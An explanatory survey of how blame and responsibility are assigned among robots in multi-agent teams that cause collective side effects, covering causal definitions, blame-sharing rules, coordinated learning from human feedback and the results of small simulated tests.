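*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies a version of the but-for test to sets of actions taken by a team. A set is a but-for cause if changing all of its actions could have prevented the outcome but changing only some of them could not. Three of the four robots have to leave to open the corridor, so each of the four possible trios is a cause. The test identifies the groups that caused the harm, but not how much responsibility each member has.

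### How close each robot came to being decisive

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that can count an individual robot as a cause of harm. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates it with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had voted for the opponent, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. Halpern and Pearl count an action as a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, meaning an imagined change to other facts, such as those five votes. They also require that the contingency alone would not change the outcome.

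In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares this definition with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Each of the four robots also passes that test, because it belongs to a pair that can block the corridor, and the other robot in the pair could not block it alone.

Chockler and Halpern turn the yes-or-no answer into a degree of responsibility:

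$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent becomes decisive. If the agent is not a cause, its degree is 0. Each supporter has a degree of 1/6 in the 11–0 election and 1 in a 6–5 election.

Robot 1 becomes decisive if two of the other three robots in the corridor are absent, because it and the remaining robot then block the corridor together. So $k=2$, and each of the four robots has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. The fifth robot has a degree of 0, because its being somewhere else never causes the corridor to be blocked.

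These degrees add up to 4/3, as the definition does not require them to add up to 1. If only two robots block the corridor, each has a degree of 1 and the total is 2. In the reservoir example, eighteen pumps are enough to cause the collapse and twenty are running, so each pump also has a degree of 1/3 and the total is almost 7. The degree measures how close an agent was to being decisive, and designers would have to rescale it before using it as a share of a joint penalty.

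The result also depends on how the investigator models the events. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, both are causes with a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy is no longer a cause. Similarly, if the harm is that the worker had to stop at the moment the second robot entered the corridor, the first two robots have a degree of 1 each and the two that arrived later have a degree of 0. The later two may still have made the delay longer, so the investigator has to decide which harm to explain.

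### What the agent knew and what it could afford

A robot can cause harm without being at fault. Chockler and Halpern therefore define an agent's degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility it should have expected given its beliefs before it acted. In a firing squad of ten where one unknown rifle has a live bullet, the marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10 if they consider every rifle equally likely to have the bullet.

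Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a different measure, blameworthiness, which also considers what it would have cost the agent to act otherwise. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give it in this form:

$$\max_{a'} \ \delta_{a,a'} \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

The agent took action $a$ and could have taken $a'$. The term $\delta_{a,a'}$ is how much less likely the agent believed the harm was under $a'$ than under $a$, $c$ is the cost of an action, and $N$ determines how much a high cost excuses the agent. If $a'$ is a detour with a cost four points higher than that of $a$, and $N$ is 100, the extra cost reduces the agent's blameworthiness by 4%.

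Suppose robot 1 believes that each of the other three robots will enter the corridor with probability one half. It expects a blockage with probability 7/8 if it enters and 1/2 if it doesn't, so its blameworthiness is $0.375 \times 0.96 = 0.36$. If it is certain that all three will enter, its blameworthiness is 0. Its degree of blame is 0.60 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, so certainty that the others will do the harm removes its blameworthiness but not its degree of blame.

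Friedenberg and Halpern think a group can still be to blame for harm that no member could have prevented alone. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and its fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Each was right about the others and has a blameworthiness close to 0, but the group is clearly to blame.

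They therefore apply the formula to groups. They compare how much harm was likely with how much would have been likely if the group had coordinated, and account for the effort coordinating would have taken. Group blameworthiness is low for fishermen with no common language and high for fishermen who could easily have agreed on fines. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members.

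In the corridor, any three robots could have prevented the blockage by taking a detour, which would have lost them 12 points in total. If coordinating loses no further points, the group's blameworthiness is 0.88 and each robot's share is 0.22. If coordinating loses another 60 points, the group's blameworthiness falls to 0.28 and each robot's share to 0.07.

This approach can also assign blame to agents that behaved well. Friedenberg and Halpern calculate the blameworthiness of several members of a seven-person committee that fails to pass a bill everyone wants. One member who voted for the bill still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because that member could have pressured the others. By the same reasoning, the fifth robot would deserve some blame if it could have helped the other four coordinate.

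Someone must also decide whose beliefs the measures should use. Both 2024 methods assume that the robots do not know about the side effect beforehand. A robot that gives the harm a probability of zero has no blameworthiness when judged by its own beliefs, however easy the detour was. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 by that standard, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, because the danger is well documented. If a robot's designers left the worker out of its model, it is harder to say that the robot should have known about the worker, and the argument applies better to the designers.

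### What a fair rule would have to guarantee

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, list properties that a good rule for dividing blame should have and check which rules have them. They divide the blame for a team's shortfall, the difference between the best total reward it could have earned and what its actual policies earn. They also calculate how much each subgroup could have improved the result by changing its own policies while everyone else's stayed the same.

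They compare the *Shapley value* with four other rules for assigning blame. *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than the improvement it could have made. The *Banzhaf index* differs from the Shapley value only in giving every group equal weight. *Average participation*, which they introduce, takes the improvement each group could have made and divides it equally among the members who make a difference to at least one group. An agent's blame is the average of its shares over all groups.

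The last row of the table shows the result of each rule for the corridor, using a penalty of 10 and not counting detours. The fifth robot's penalty is 0 under every rule.

| Property | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the shortfall | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total blame equals the shortfall | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker form |
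| No subgroup gets more blame than it could have fixed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Agents with equal effects get equal blame | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that makes no difference gets no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blame depends only on marginal contributions and never falls when they rise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Performing better never increases an agent's blame | No | Yes | No | No | Weaker form |
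| *Blame for each of the four robots* | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0.81 |

Every robot's share of the penalty is 0 under the rule that no subgroup should be blamed for more harm than it could have prevented, even though that rule sounds fair. A stable division of the penalty also gives every robot 0. The Banzhaf index assigns too much, a total of 15 for a penalty of 10.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for assigning blame can always meet four conditions: the blame adds up to the whole shortfall, equal agents are treated equally, agents that make no difference get no blame, and better performance never increases an agent's blame. The Shapley value breaks the last condition. For example, two robots would earn 10 points by lifting a table together, but robot 2 never comes. If robot 1 waits at the table, the team earns nothing and robot 1's blame is 0.5. If robot 1 does a small job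 worth 1 point instead, its blame rises to 4.5, so an agent minimising its blame would keep waiting. The blame rises because robot 2 could no longer have earned the team 10 points just by coming to the table.

Causes and incentives are therefore hard to separate once agents know how an investigator will judge them. The 2026 paper *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* also examines how agents should choose strategies when they know how responsibility will be assigned.

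In one of the 2021 experiments, four agents repeatedly choose between two levels of a graph and lose a point whenever too few of them choose the lower one. All four always choose the upper level. When one agent moving down would be enough, marginal contribution assigns more blame in total than the shortfall. When two have to move, both marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assign no blame. The Shapley value always accounts for the whole shortfall, while average participation assigns less blame the more agents have to move. The corridor corresponds to the version in which three have to move.

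Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested what happens when investigators have to estimate the agents' policies. Applying the Shapley value to a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the error grew as the estimates became more uncertain. A cautious version, which assigns each agent the least blame consistent with the evidence, avoids this error but leaves more of the shortfall unassigned.

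### When the other agents would have reacted

The calculations so far have changed one robot's actions and kept the others' fixed, but real agents might have responded to the change. In an example from the 2022 paper, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin who is watching poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. A later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

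The paper's remedy is to count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined alternative, and to treat other actions that must change as contingencies. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the older definitions on a card game in which two agents play as a team and fail to win. In at least half of the games with 12 agent actions, the later Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly included two or more of those actions in a cause. Correcting the definitions' errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112% in the most affected games, depending on the rule for assigning responsibility.

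*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2023) measures how much of an action's effect passes through other agents' reactions. The paper simulates an AI that recommends treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician who can override the AI. A different recommendation might have saved a patient because the treatment was better, or only because it would have prompted the clinician to override the AI. When the clinician was fairly trusting of the AI, close to 40% of the alternative recommendations that would very probably have saved the patient would have worked largely through the clinician's reaction.

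A follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the effect further. In one simulated case, overriding the AI at a certain step would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. About 54% of that effect comes from the change in the patient's condition and 46% from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards. If the clinician could not be expected to predict the AI's reactions, the clinician would get 73.5% of the blame for not overriding it.

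Such figures require strong assumptions, because data on actual events are not enough to determine what would have happened otherwise. In the 2023 tests, one wrong assumption about the role of chance could make the estimates much less accurate. In the corridor, the method adds nothing while the robots follow fixed routes and ignore one another. It would matter if they adapted, for instance if another robot replaced any robot that left.

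### Holding the team or its designers responsible

Another possibility is that the group is responsible and its members are not. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination and not from any one ingredient. On this view, it is a mistake to require the members' shares of responsibility to add up to the group's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a governance framework from 2026, similarly notes that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

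Four robots in a corridor may not be the kind of thing that can be responsible. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as one agent when treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does, including after someone intervenes. The paper applies this test to five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens who vote on pollution levels. Compared with always predicting the original pollution levels, treating each country as a single agent reduced the prediction error by 95.0% under one voting system and 88.6% under another, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

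They also prove that a group is not an agent in any useful sense if each member's policy would stay the same when the other members' policies or the environment changed, provided that the group-level description keeps all the information the group acts on. This result covers robots that follow policies fixed in advance. Robots that learn together from a joint penalty adjust to one another, so their team might count as an agent. But Jørgensen and colleagues offer a way to predict behaviour rather than a theory of responsibility, so this would show that the team pursues a goal, such as fast deliveries, but not that it is to blame for a side effect of that goal.

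It is more natural to hold the designers responsible. They decided how many robots to use and left the worker out of the reward, and they could have rerouted three robots at once. Unlike any of the robots, they pass the ordinary but-for test. In a real case, Waymo's cars would not have honked at one another without the rule the company had programmed. Designers can also run tests and ask the people who use the corridor, so it is reasonable to judge them by what they should have known.

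This answer also has limits. In a large team, a designer who tested carefully could still miss the one harmful trio. Investigators may also not be able to trace a harm to a particular decision. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), when one AI agent delegates a task to another, the log may record what the second agent did but not that the first one asked for it. Finally, the answer works best when one organisation designs the whole team. If four companies each send one robot into the corridor, each company is in the same position as its robot, because keeping that robot out would not have helped the worker.

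## How do agents find out about the harm and coordinate to avoid it?

Of the two 2024 methods, only Choudhury and colleagues' includes a procedure for both discovering a collective side effect and agreeing on which robots will give way. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, the monitor already has a model of the harm, and the robots replan separately.

### Too many combinations to test

A group of 25 robots contains 300 pairs and 2,300 trios. With 100 states and 5 actions per robot, a pair has $500^2 = 250{,}000$ combinations of states and actions, and a trio has 125 million. Testing every combination would take 75 million tests for the pairs and about 288 billion for the trios.

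Testing the whole team at once is more efficient, because each test covers all 2,300 trios. Suppose each robot is in the corridor with a large shelf in 5 of its 100 states. If a tester puts one particular trio into random states, all three block the corridor in only one test out of 8,000. If the tester puts all 25 robots into random states, at least three are in the corridor in about 13% of tests. But somebody has to watch 25 robots at once and work out which ones caused the problem. These figures, like the later ones for robots on a noisy floor, are new calculations.

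### Learning the penalty from people

In Choudhury and colleagues' method, a simulator shows joint actions to a person, who approves or disapproves of each one. An approved joint action gets no penalty, and a disapproved one gets a fixed penalty, such as 10. The simulator can select which joint actions to show in two ways.

With random queries, it picks joint states and actions at random, without repeats, until its question budget runs out. This avoids bias towards the robots' usual routes but can easily miss rare harm. For one trio in the corridor example, 1,000 random questions have only a 12% chance of including a blockage, and raising that to 95% would take about 24,000. In a longer version of their paper, Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to answer enough questions when there are many agents. Many questions would also concern situations that working robots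 never reach. In their 2022 work on single agents, Saisubramanian and colleagues add that people may struggle to judge an action in isolation, because it does not show what the agent is doing overall.

The alternative is to show people trajectories in which the robots mostly follow the best policies for their own tasks but occasionally try a random action. People judge what the robots do along the way, so the questions concentrate on situations that actually occur. However, these trajectories provide little information about what would happen if the robots changed their routes, as they will once they start avoiding harm. Changes by several robots at once are covered especially poorly. If three robots each act randomly in 10% of steps, exactly one acts randomly in 24% of steps, but all three do so together in only one step out of 1,000.

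Research on a related problem confirms that the data must include more than the intended behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from preferences between pairs of trajectories. Although a single agent can learn its best policy from data that cover only that policy, they proved that several agents cannot, in general, find an equilibrium from data that cover only the equilibrium. The data are sufficient if they also cover every change one agent could make alone.

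That condition is too weak for many collective side effects. For example, four robots in a corridor that any two can block may already be in equilibrium. To learn that the corridor would open if three of them left, they need data in which three leave. The condition is also hard to check. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) criticises it as circular, because people would already need to know the equilibrium to tell whether the data are sufficient to find it.

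### From answers to a penalty function

People can judge only a small sample of joint actions, so the simulator uses a random forest to predict the penalty for the rest. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. For example, one tree might check whether robot 1 is pushing a box over a noisy surface, and then whether robot 2 is doing the same. It can then predict noise in places that people were not asked about.

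The prediction depends on having the right information. When Saisubramanian and colleagues left floor type out of a single agent's data, the agent became worse at avoiding side effects, because the same recorded situation could be harmful on one floor and harmless on another. A forest also cannot predict a harm that is missing from its data, so if people never disapproved of anything in the sample, the predicted penalty is zero everywhere.

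Yes-or-no answers also leave out how bad the harm is. In Choudhury and colleagues' painting example, a congested corridor has a penalty of 10 if a person is nearby and 5 otherwise, but someone who disapproves of both gives the same answer for each. The paper describes the forest as predicting severity, and the experiments use a version that outputs a number. But if every disapproved example has a penalty of 10, a prediction of 5 may only mean that people disapproved of half the similar examples. A scale with several levels of disapproval would help, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that their single-agent framework can handle one.

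Other kinds of feedback are harder to extend to teams. Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested corrections, in which a person stops the agent and specifies an acceptable action. The agent then treats all other actions in that state as unacceptable. Suppose two robots have 25 joint actions, and only the one in which both push is noisy. If a person corrects it to "robot 1 waits and robot 2 pushes", the robots would treat the other 24 as unacceptable, although 23 of them are harmless.

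### What perfect feedback hides

Choudhury and colleagues assume that people's answers contain no errors and that the forest captures them correctly. When harm is rare, even a small error rate matters. Suppose one question in 400 shows a harmful joint action, and people answer 2% of questions wrongly. Among 10,000 questions, they would disapprove of about 25 harmful actions and 200 harmless ones. Almost nine out of ten disapprovals would be wrong, and the robots might take detours to avoid harmless actions. Averaging over many trees can smooth out scattered errors, but it can also hide a rare harm.

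*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a harsher case, in which an attacker alters a fraction of the preference data. If the data cover only an equilibrium and the departures from it that one agent could make alone, the attack's contribution to the error bound grows in proportion to the number of agents and to the square root of the altered fraction. Halving that fraction therefore reduces the contribution by only about 29%. The bound is a worst-case guarantee for agents with separate preferences, so it does not predict how much a few honest mistakes would mislead a team of robots.

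Rustagi and Saisubramanian's central monitor avoids these problems if its designers give it a correct model, but they can only do that for harm they have thought of. A monitor that learned its model from human feedback would have the same problems with sampling and errors.

### Why a correct penalty is not enough

Even if two robots know the exact penalty for noise, they still need to agree on who goes first. Suppose each is about to push a box across a noisy floor, and the team receives a penalty of 10 if they push at the same time. If each expects the other to push, both wait and neither makes progress. If each expects the other to wait, both push and make the noise. If each tosses its own coin to decide, they still push together a quarter of the time and wait together another quarter.

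Agents that learn separately can also settle on a poor arrangement. *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs* (Zhang and Lesser, 2011) gives an example with four sensors in a row and a target between each pair of neighbours. Two neighbours earn a reward if they both watch the target between them, and the rewards for the three targets are 50, 60 and 50. If the sensors learn independently and split each reward evenly, the middle two learn to watch the middle target, for a total of 60. The best total is 100, which they would earn if the first two sensors watched the first target and the last two watched the last. But the second sensor gets 30 for the middle target and only 25 for the first, so it has no reason to switch.

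### Coordinated lexicographic Q-learning

Choudhury and colleagues combine Zhang and Lesser's solution to this problem with a task-first ordering and slack. They call the result coordinated lexicographic Q-learning. Each step of training works as follows:

1. Each robot looks up the Q-values for its own task and discards the actions that its slack rules out.
2. It sends its remaining actions to its neighbours in the interaction graph.
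3. The robots exchange messages to find the joint action with the best total side-effect value, and carry it out.
4. Each robot updates the Q-values for its own task.
5. In each subgroup, one member acts as the delegate. It collects the states and actions of the other members and updates the subgroup's joint side-effect values.

The published pseudocode has the robots send their full lists of actions in the second step, but the text describes them sending the shortened lists, which are the ones that enforce the slack.

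For a subgroup $l$, the delegate uses the update rule

$$Q_l(s_l,a_l) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_l(s_l,a_l) + \alpha\big[r_l + \gamma\,Q_l(s_l',a_l^*)\big]$$

Here $r_l$ is the subgroup's reward, $s_l'$ is its next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much one experience changes the old estimate. A noise counts as a reward of −10, so higher values are better. One version of the paper maximises the total and the other minimises it. The two are equivalent if the version that minimises counts a noise as a positive penalty.

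The term $a_l^*$ is the subgroup's part of the best next joint action for the whole team, which may not be the best action for the subgroup by itself. In the sensor example, the best values for the three pairs are 50, 60 and 50, which add up to 160. The sensors cannot achieve this total because the second and third would each have to watch two targets at once. Zhang and Lesser first choose the best joint action, worth 100, and then split its value among the pairs, which lets each delegate update its own values separately.

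### One step on a noisy floor

Suppose robot 1 is 14 steps from its goal and robot 2 is 10 steps from its own. A robot loses one point per step, the discount factor is 0.95, and robots never slip. Each robot has a total slack of 10, so a single action may lose at most 0.5 points of task value.

| Action | Task value for robot 1 | Task value for robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −10.25 | −8.03 |
| Wait | −10.73 | −8.62 |
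| Turn back | −11.20 | −9.19 |

Waiting loses robot 1 only 0.49 points, so it keeps both pushing and waiting as options. Robot 2 would lose 0.60 points by waiting, so it can only push. Suppose the delegate's current estimates are −4 if both push and −2 if robot 1 waits while robot 2 pushes. The robots choose the second option. There is no noise, and robot 2 moves off the noisy floor, so no more noise is possible. With a learning rate of 0.1, the delegate changes the estimate for this joint action to

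$$0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.95 \times 0) = -1.8$$

If both had pushed instead, as they might while exploring, the estimate for that joint action would have fallen from −4 to $0.9 \times (-4) + 0.1 \times (-10) = -4.6$. With enough repetition, the two estimates approach 0 and −10.

The robots avoided the noise only because robot 1 was far enough from its goal. With this slack, a robot fewer than 14 steps away can never wait. If both robots were 10 steps away, both would have to push, and coordination could not prevent the noise.

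If both robots were 14 steps away, they could have the opposite problem and both wait. Three joint actions would be silent, including the one in which both wait, and all three would be equally good by the side-effect values, which cover only noise. Choudhury and colleagues do not specify how to break the tie. Designers could break it by having the robots choose the silent joint action with the highest total task value.

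Zhang and Lesser proved that their method converges to the team's best policy if the members of each subgroup can jointly observe all the relevant outside conditions, such as where the targets are. The proof is convincing for stationary sensors, but less so for moving robots. For example, if robot 2 will soon have to stop for robot 1, it will make less noise with robot 3. The joint values for robots 2 and 3 do not include robot 1's position, so they can only average over it.

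### Choosing a joint action by exchanging messages

The third step of the procedure is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each robot controls one variable, its own action. Choudhury and colleagues solve it with an algorithm called Max-Sum. For each action a robot could take, a subgroup's delegate sends that robot the best value the other members could achieve in response. The robot adds up the values from its other subgroups and passes on the total.

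In the sensor example, the delegate of the first pair tells sensor 2 that, for that pair, watching the first target is worth 50 and watching the middle one is worth 0. Sensor 2 passes these numbers to the delegate of the middle pair, and sensor 3 sends it the corresponding numbers for the last target. The middle pair's delegate can then compare 60 for the middle target with $50 + 50 = 100$ for the outer two. The sensors find the best arrangement even though none of them has the full list of rewards.

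According to Fioretto and colleagues, Max-Sum converges to an optimal solution if the graph has no cycles, but may not converge if the graph has cycles. In a chain, a number never returns to the agent that sent it, but if three robots form three noisy pairs, a number can travel around the triangle and be counted again. Treating the three robots as one subgroup removes the cycle, but requires joint values for all three. Choudhury and colleagues tested only on trees, which have no cycles.

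Ties can make coordination fail even without cycles. If both robots on the noisy floor can wait, each receives a message that pushing and waiting are equally good, provided the other responds correctly. If both then push, they make the noise they were trying to avoid. To break the tie, the robots must either have one of them choose first and announce its choice, or add tiny random differences to the values.

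### When coordination becomes too expensive

Fioretto and colleagues note that finding the best solution to a distributed constraint optimisation problem is NP-hard. Some of the exact algorithms they review need little memory, but the number of messages they send can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Another, DPOP, sends few messages, but their size can grow exponentially with how densely the agents are connected.

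Max-Sum needs less computation when subgroups are small, because a delegate compares only its own subgroup's joint actions in the current state. The number of joint values is a greater obstacle, since the delegate needs one for every combination of its subgroup's states and actions. A pair of warehouse robots requires 250,000 values, and a trio requires 125 million. The method therefore suits harm caused by pairs, such as noise, better than harm that takes three robots, such as blocking a corridor.

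The robots also have to solve a new problem at every step. Choudhury and colleagues train them for 2,000 episodes, so if each episode lasted 20 steps, the robots would have to solve 40,000 problems. Rustagi and Saisubramanian reject the approach because distributed constraint optimisation is intractable for large problems. This is true in general, but some large problems are easy to solve, such as one where the robots form a long chain and only neighbours interact.

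In *Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication*, Zhang and Lesser reduce the number of messages by letting agents learn when coordination is worthwhile. Each agent estimates how much value it might lose by not coordinating with a subgroup in its current situation. It then coordinates with the smallest set of agents that keeps this loss within a limit. A robot might therefore exchange messages with its neighbour on a noisy floor but not on a quiet one.

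This still requires knowing in advance which agents can cause harm together, because each agent starts with a list of the others that might affect it. The interaction graph of Choudhury and colleagues has the same limitation. If the designers omit a noisy pair from the graph, no delegate stores that pair's joint values. Even if a person disapproved every time the two robots pushed together, the robots could not use this feedback to coordinate. Adding every possible pair would avoid such gaps, but would create cycles and many more messages.

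### Coordinating through a supervisor

With Rustagi and Saisubramanian's central supervisor, each of 25 robots sends in one policy and receives one set of penalties. If the same robots formed a chain and used Max-Sum, they would need at least 48 messages to choose each joint action, or at least 4,800 for a 100-step job.

The extra messages let the robots respond to what the others are doing at the time. Robot 1 can wait when robot 2 is about to push and carry on when it is not, whereas a fixed penalty for being in a certain place applies in both cases. If the robots replan separately, both can also end up giving way, since identical robots with identical penalties make identical plans. The supervisor can prevent this by having only one of them replan, but it needs a rule for choosing between robots that are equally to blame.

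Coordinating directly gives the robots more privacy because they do not have to share the models they use for their own tasks, whereas the supervisor needs everyone's policy. But they still reveal some information. On the noisy floor, when robot 2 does not offer to wait, robot 1 can infer that robot 2 is within 13 steps of its goal. The delegate also receives the states and actions of everyone in its subgroup. Fioretto and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in algorithms that let one agent decide for several others. This usually improves efficiency but gives that agent access to private information.

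A supervisor is a single point of failure during planning, because one mistake in its model can distort every robot's penalties. But once it has distributed the penalties, the robots can keep working without it. Robots that coordinate directly depend on their delegates and communication links the whole time. If a delegate fails, its subgroup loses the joint values, but distant subgroups may be unaffected.

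Sometimes people can change the environment so the robots no longer have to coordinate. Saisubramanian and colleagues developed a single-agent method in which a person looks at samples of the agent's planned routes and picks the modification that reduces side effects the most relative to its cost. To use it for a team, the person would have to look at all the robots' routes together. A rubber mat on the noisy floor would let both robots push at once, even when they are too close to their goals to have enough slack to wait.

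## How well have the methods worked in tests?

The published tests of both methods are small. In May 2024, Choudhury and colleagues published tests on simulated teams of four to seven robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian, who released a first version of their paper in 2024 and presented the work at a robotics conference in May 2025, simulated up to 100 robots and ran a trial with two real ones. Both methods removed a large share of the side effects. However, the best result for coordinated learning seems to have slowed the robots' own work considerably, and the penalties in RECON's tests were for harm that a single robot could do.

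### Box pushers and painters

In the box-pushing test of Choudhury and colleagues, each robot has its own area, usually a grid of 5 by 5 squares, and has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible. Each move succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise the robot slides off course. Some squares have a noisy surface, which the robots' models don't include. When neighbours push boxes across noisy squares at the same time, the team receives a penalty of 10. In the painting test, each robot paints its own part of a building, and the team receives a penalty when more than one robot enters a narrow corridor.

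Both penalties are zero for a robot on its own, so these tests measure collective harm, but only harm that two robots can cause together.

Choudhury and colleagues compared three ways of learning, all of which put the task first and allow some slack:

- In coordinated learning, neighbours exchange messages to choose a joint action.
- In the equal-split method, the members of a subgroup divide each joint penalty equally and then learn separately.
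- In the independent method, each robot has a penalty function of its own.

The independent method adapts a single-agent method from *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020). Choudhury and colleagues assumed that an ideal source supplied the individual penalties. They acknowledge that such a source would be hard to find in practice, because the harm comes from the interaction between robots.

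Each test used five randomly generated layouts, and the robots were trained five times on each. With six box-pushing robots, coordinated learning removed about 60% of the side effects and the equal-split method removed about 50%. The robots kept at least 90% of their task value however much slack they had.

The gap between the two methods is modest, probably because the groups are small. A robot that splits a penalty of 10 with one neighbour still receives 5, which is a strong reason to change course.

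With five painting robots, coordinated learning tended to beat the equal-split method only when the slack was more than 40% of the task value, yet the robots gave up less than 5% of that value. They needed much more slack than they used because the slack rule limits the loss from each single action.

### What the 90% reduction cost

Seven box-pushing robots achieved the best result, removing 90% of their side effects through coordinated learning. Choudhury and colleagues repeat this figure in a two-page summary and conclude that the method does not use much slack. Their full paper lists the slack each robot used, and the seven-robot team is an exception. The table gives the averages.

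| Robots | Grid for each robot | Coordinated | Equal split | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 × 5 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5 × 5 | 7.3% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 5 × 5 | 2.6% | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 7 × 7 | 35.9% | 45.7% | 26.4% |

These are percentages of each robot's slack, which Choudhury and colleagues set at 100% in this test. Elsewhere in the paper they express slack as a percentage of the best possible task value, so the slack here apparently equalled that whole value. If so, the percentage of slack used is also the percentage of task value lost, and six robots lost 2.6% of their task value on average, while seven lost more than a third.

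Suppose a robot has a 20-step job, loses one point per step and never slips. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Choudhury and colleagues used, a 2.6% loss of task value means the job takes about 21 steps, and a 35.9% loss means it takes about 40. Discounting reduces the measured effect of long delays, so even a robot that never finished would lose only 56% of its task value. The paper does not report how many robots finished.

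Grid size may explain the jump better than the seventh robot does. Under the same assumptions, a slack of 100% lets a robot pause for a step only if its job takes at least 14 steps. The longest job on a small grid, fetching a box from the opposite corner and pushing it back, takes 16 steps. On a large grid it takes 24, and the robot can pause at any point until it is six steps from the end. Many robots on small grids could therefore never have waited for a neighbour, which would account for their small losses and their smaller reduction in noise. This explanation comes from a new calculation that fits the results but does not prove the cause.

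The grid grew with the team, so the tests cannot show how team size alone affects the method's performance. The four-robot test also differed because one robot had three neighbours, while robots in the larger teams had at most two.

Coordination still worked better than the equal-split method. In the seven-robot test, the equal-split robots lost more of their task value and removed fewer side effects than the coordinated robots. Robots that learn separately can also share the burden very unevenly. In the four-robot test, one equal-split robot used 21.6% of its slack while two others used less than 1% each. With coordination, no robot in that team used more than 7.1%. The independent robots usually lost the least task value, but they also removed the fewest side effects.

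### Learning from approval and disapproval

In another test, teams of five robots used a penalty that a random forest predicted from people's approval or disapproval of sample joint actions. When the simulator chose the box-pushing samples at random, the robots did better as the number of questions rose, and their performance ended up close to that of robots given the exact penalty.

When the samples came from the robots' usual routes, the results went up and down as the number of questions grew. Choudhury and colleagues attribute this to the samples' narrow coverage. In the painting test, random samples did better at first, but with enough questions both kinds of sample led to a reduction of about 50%.

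Random questions probably worked well because the problem was small. A robot on a 5-by-5 grid has 50 recorded states, since it is on one of 25 squares and is either pushing a box or not. Two robots have 2,500 joint states, which a modest number of questions can cover reasonably well, but three would have 125,000. The answers also contained no mistakes, so the test does not show how well the method would work with answers from real people.

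### RECON in simulation

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON, their method of splitting a joint penalty according to blame, on three simulated jobs. In the first, underwater robots modelled on salps, which are jelly-like sea animals, carry chemical samples across a 20-by-20 grid and can damage coral when several of them pass close to it. In the second, robots cook soup on a 15-by-15 kitchen grid while a fifth of the team cleans up, and the harm comes from handling food near smelly rubbish bins. The third takes place in the warehouse with narrow corridors and large shelves.

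They compared RECON with untreated robots, which consider only their own tasks, and with adapted versions of two other methods, the difference reward and Alamdari and colleagues' considerate agent. They also tested a generalised RECON, which uses supervised learning to predict a robot's penalty from a few facts about its situation. For the underwater robots, these are the type of sample and whether coral is nearby. In the warehouse, they are the size of the shelf, how far the robot has got with it, and whether the robot is in a corridor.

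The prediction does not use the robot's position, so a robot with a large shelf receives a similar penalty in any corridor, including one that no robot has used yet. This reduces the risk that robots leave one corridor only to block another. But like the basic version of RECON, the prediction still does not account for where the other robots are.

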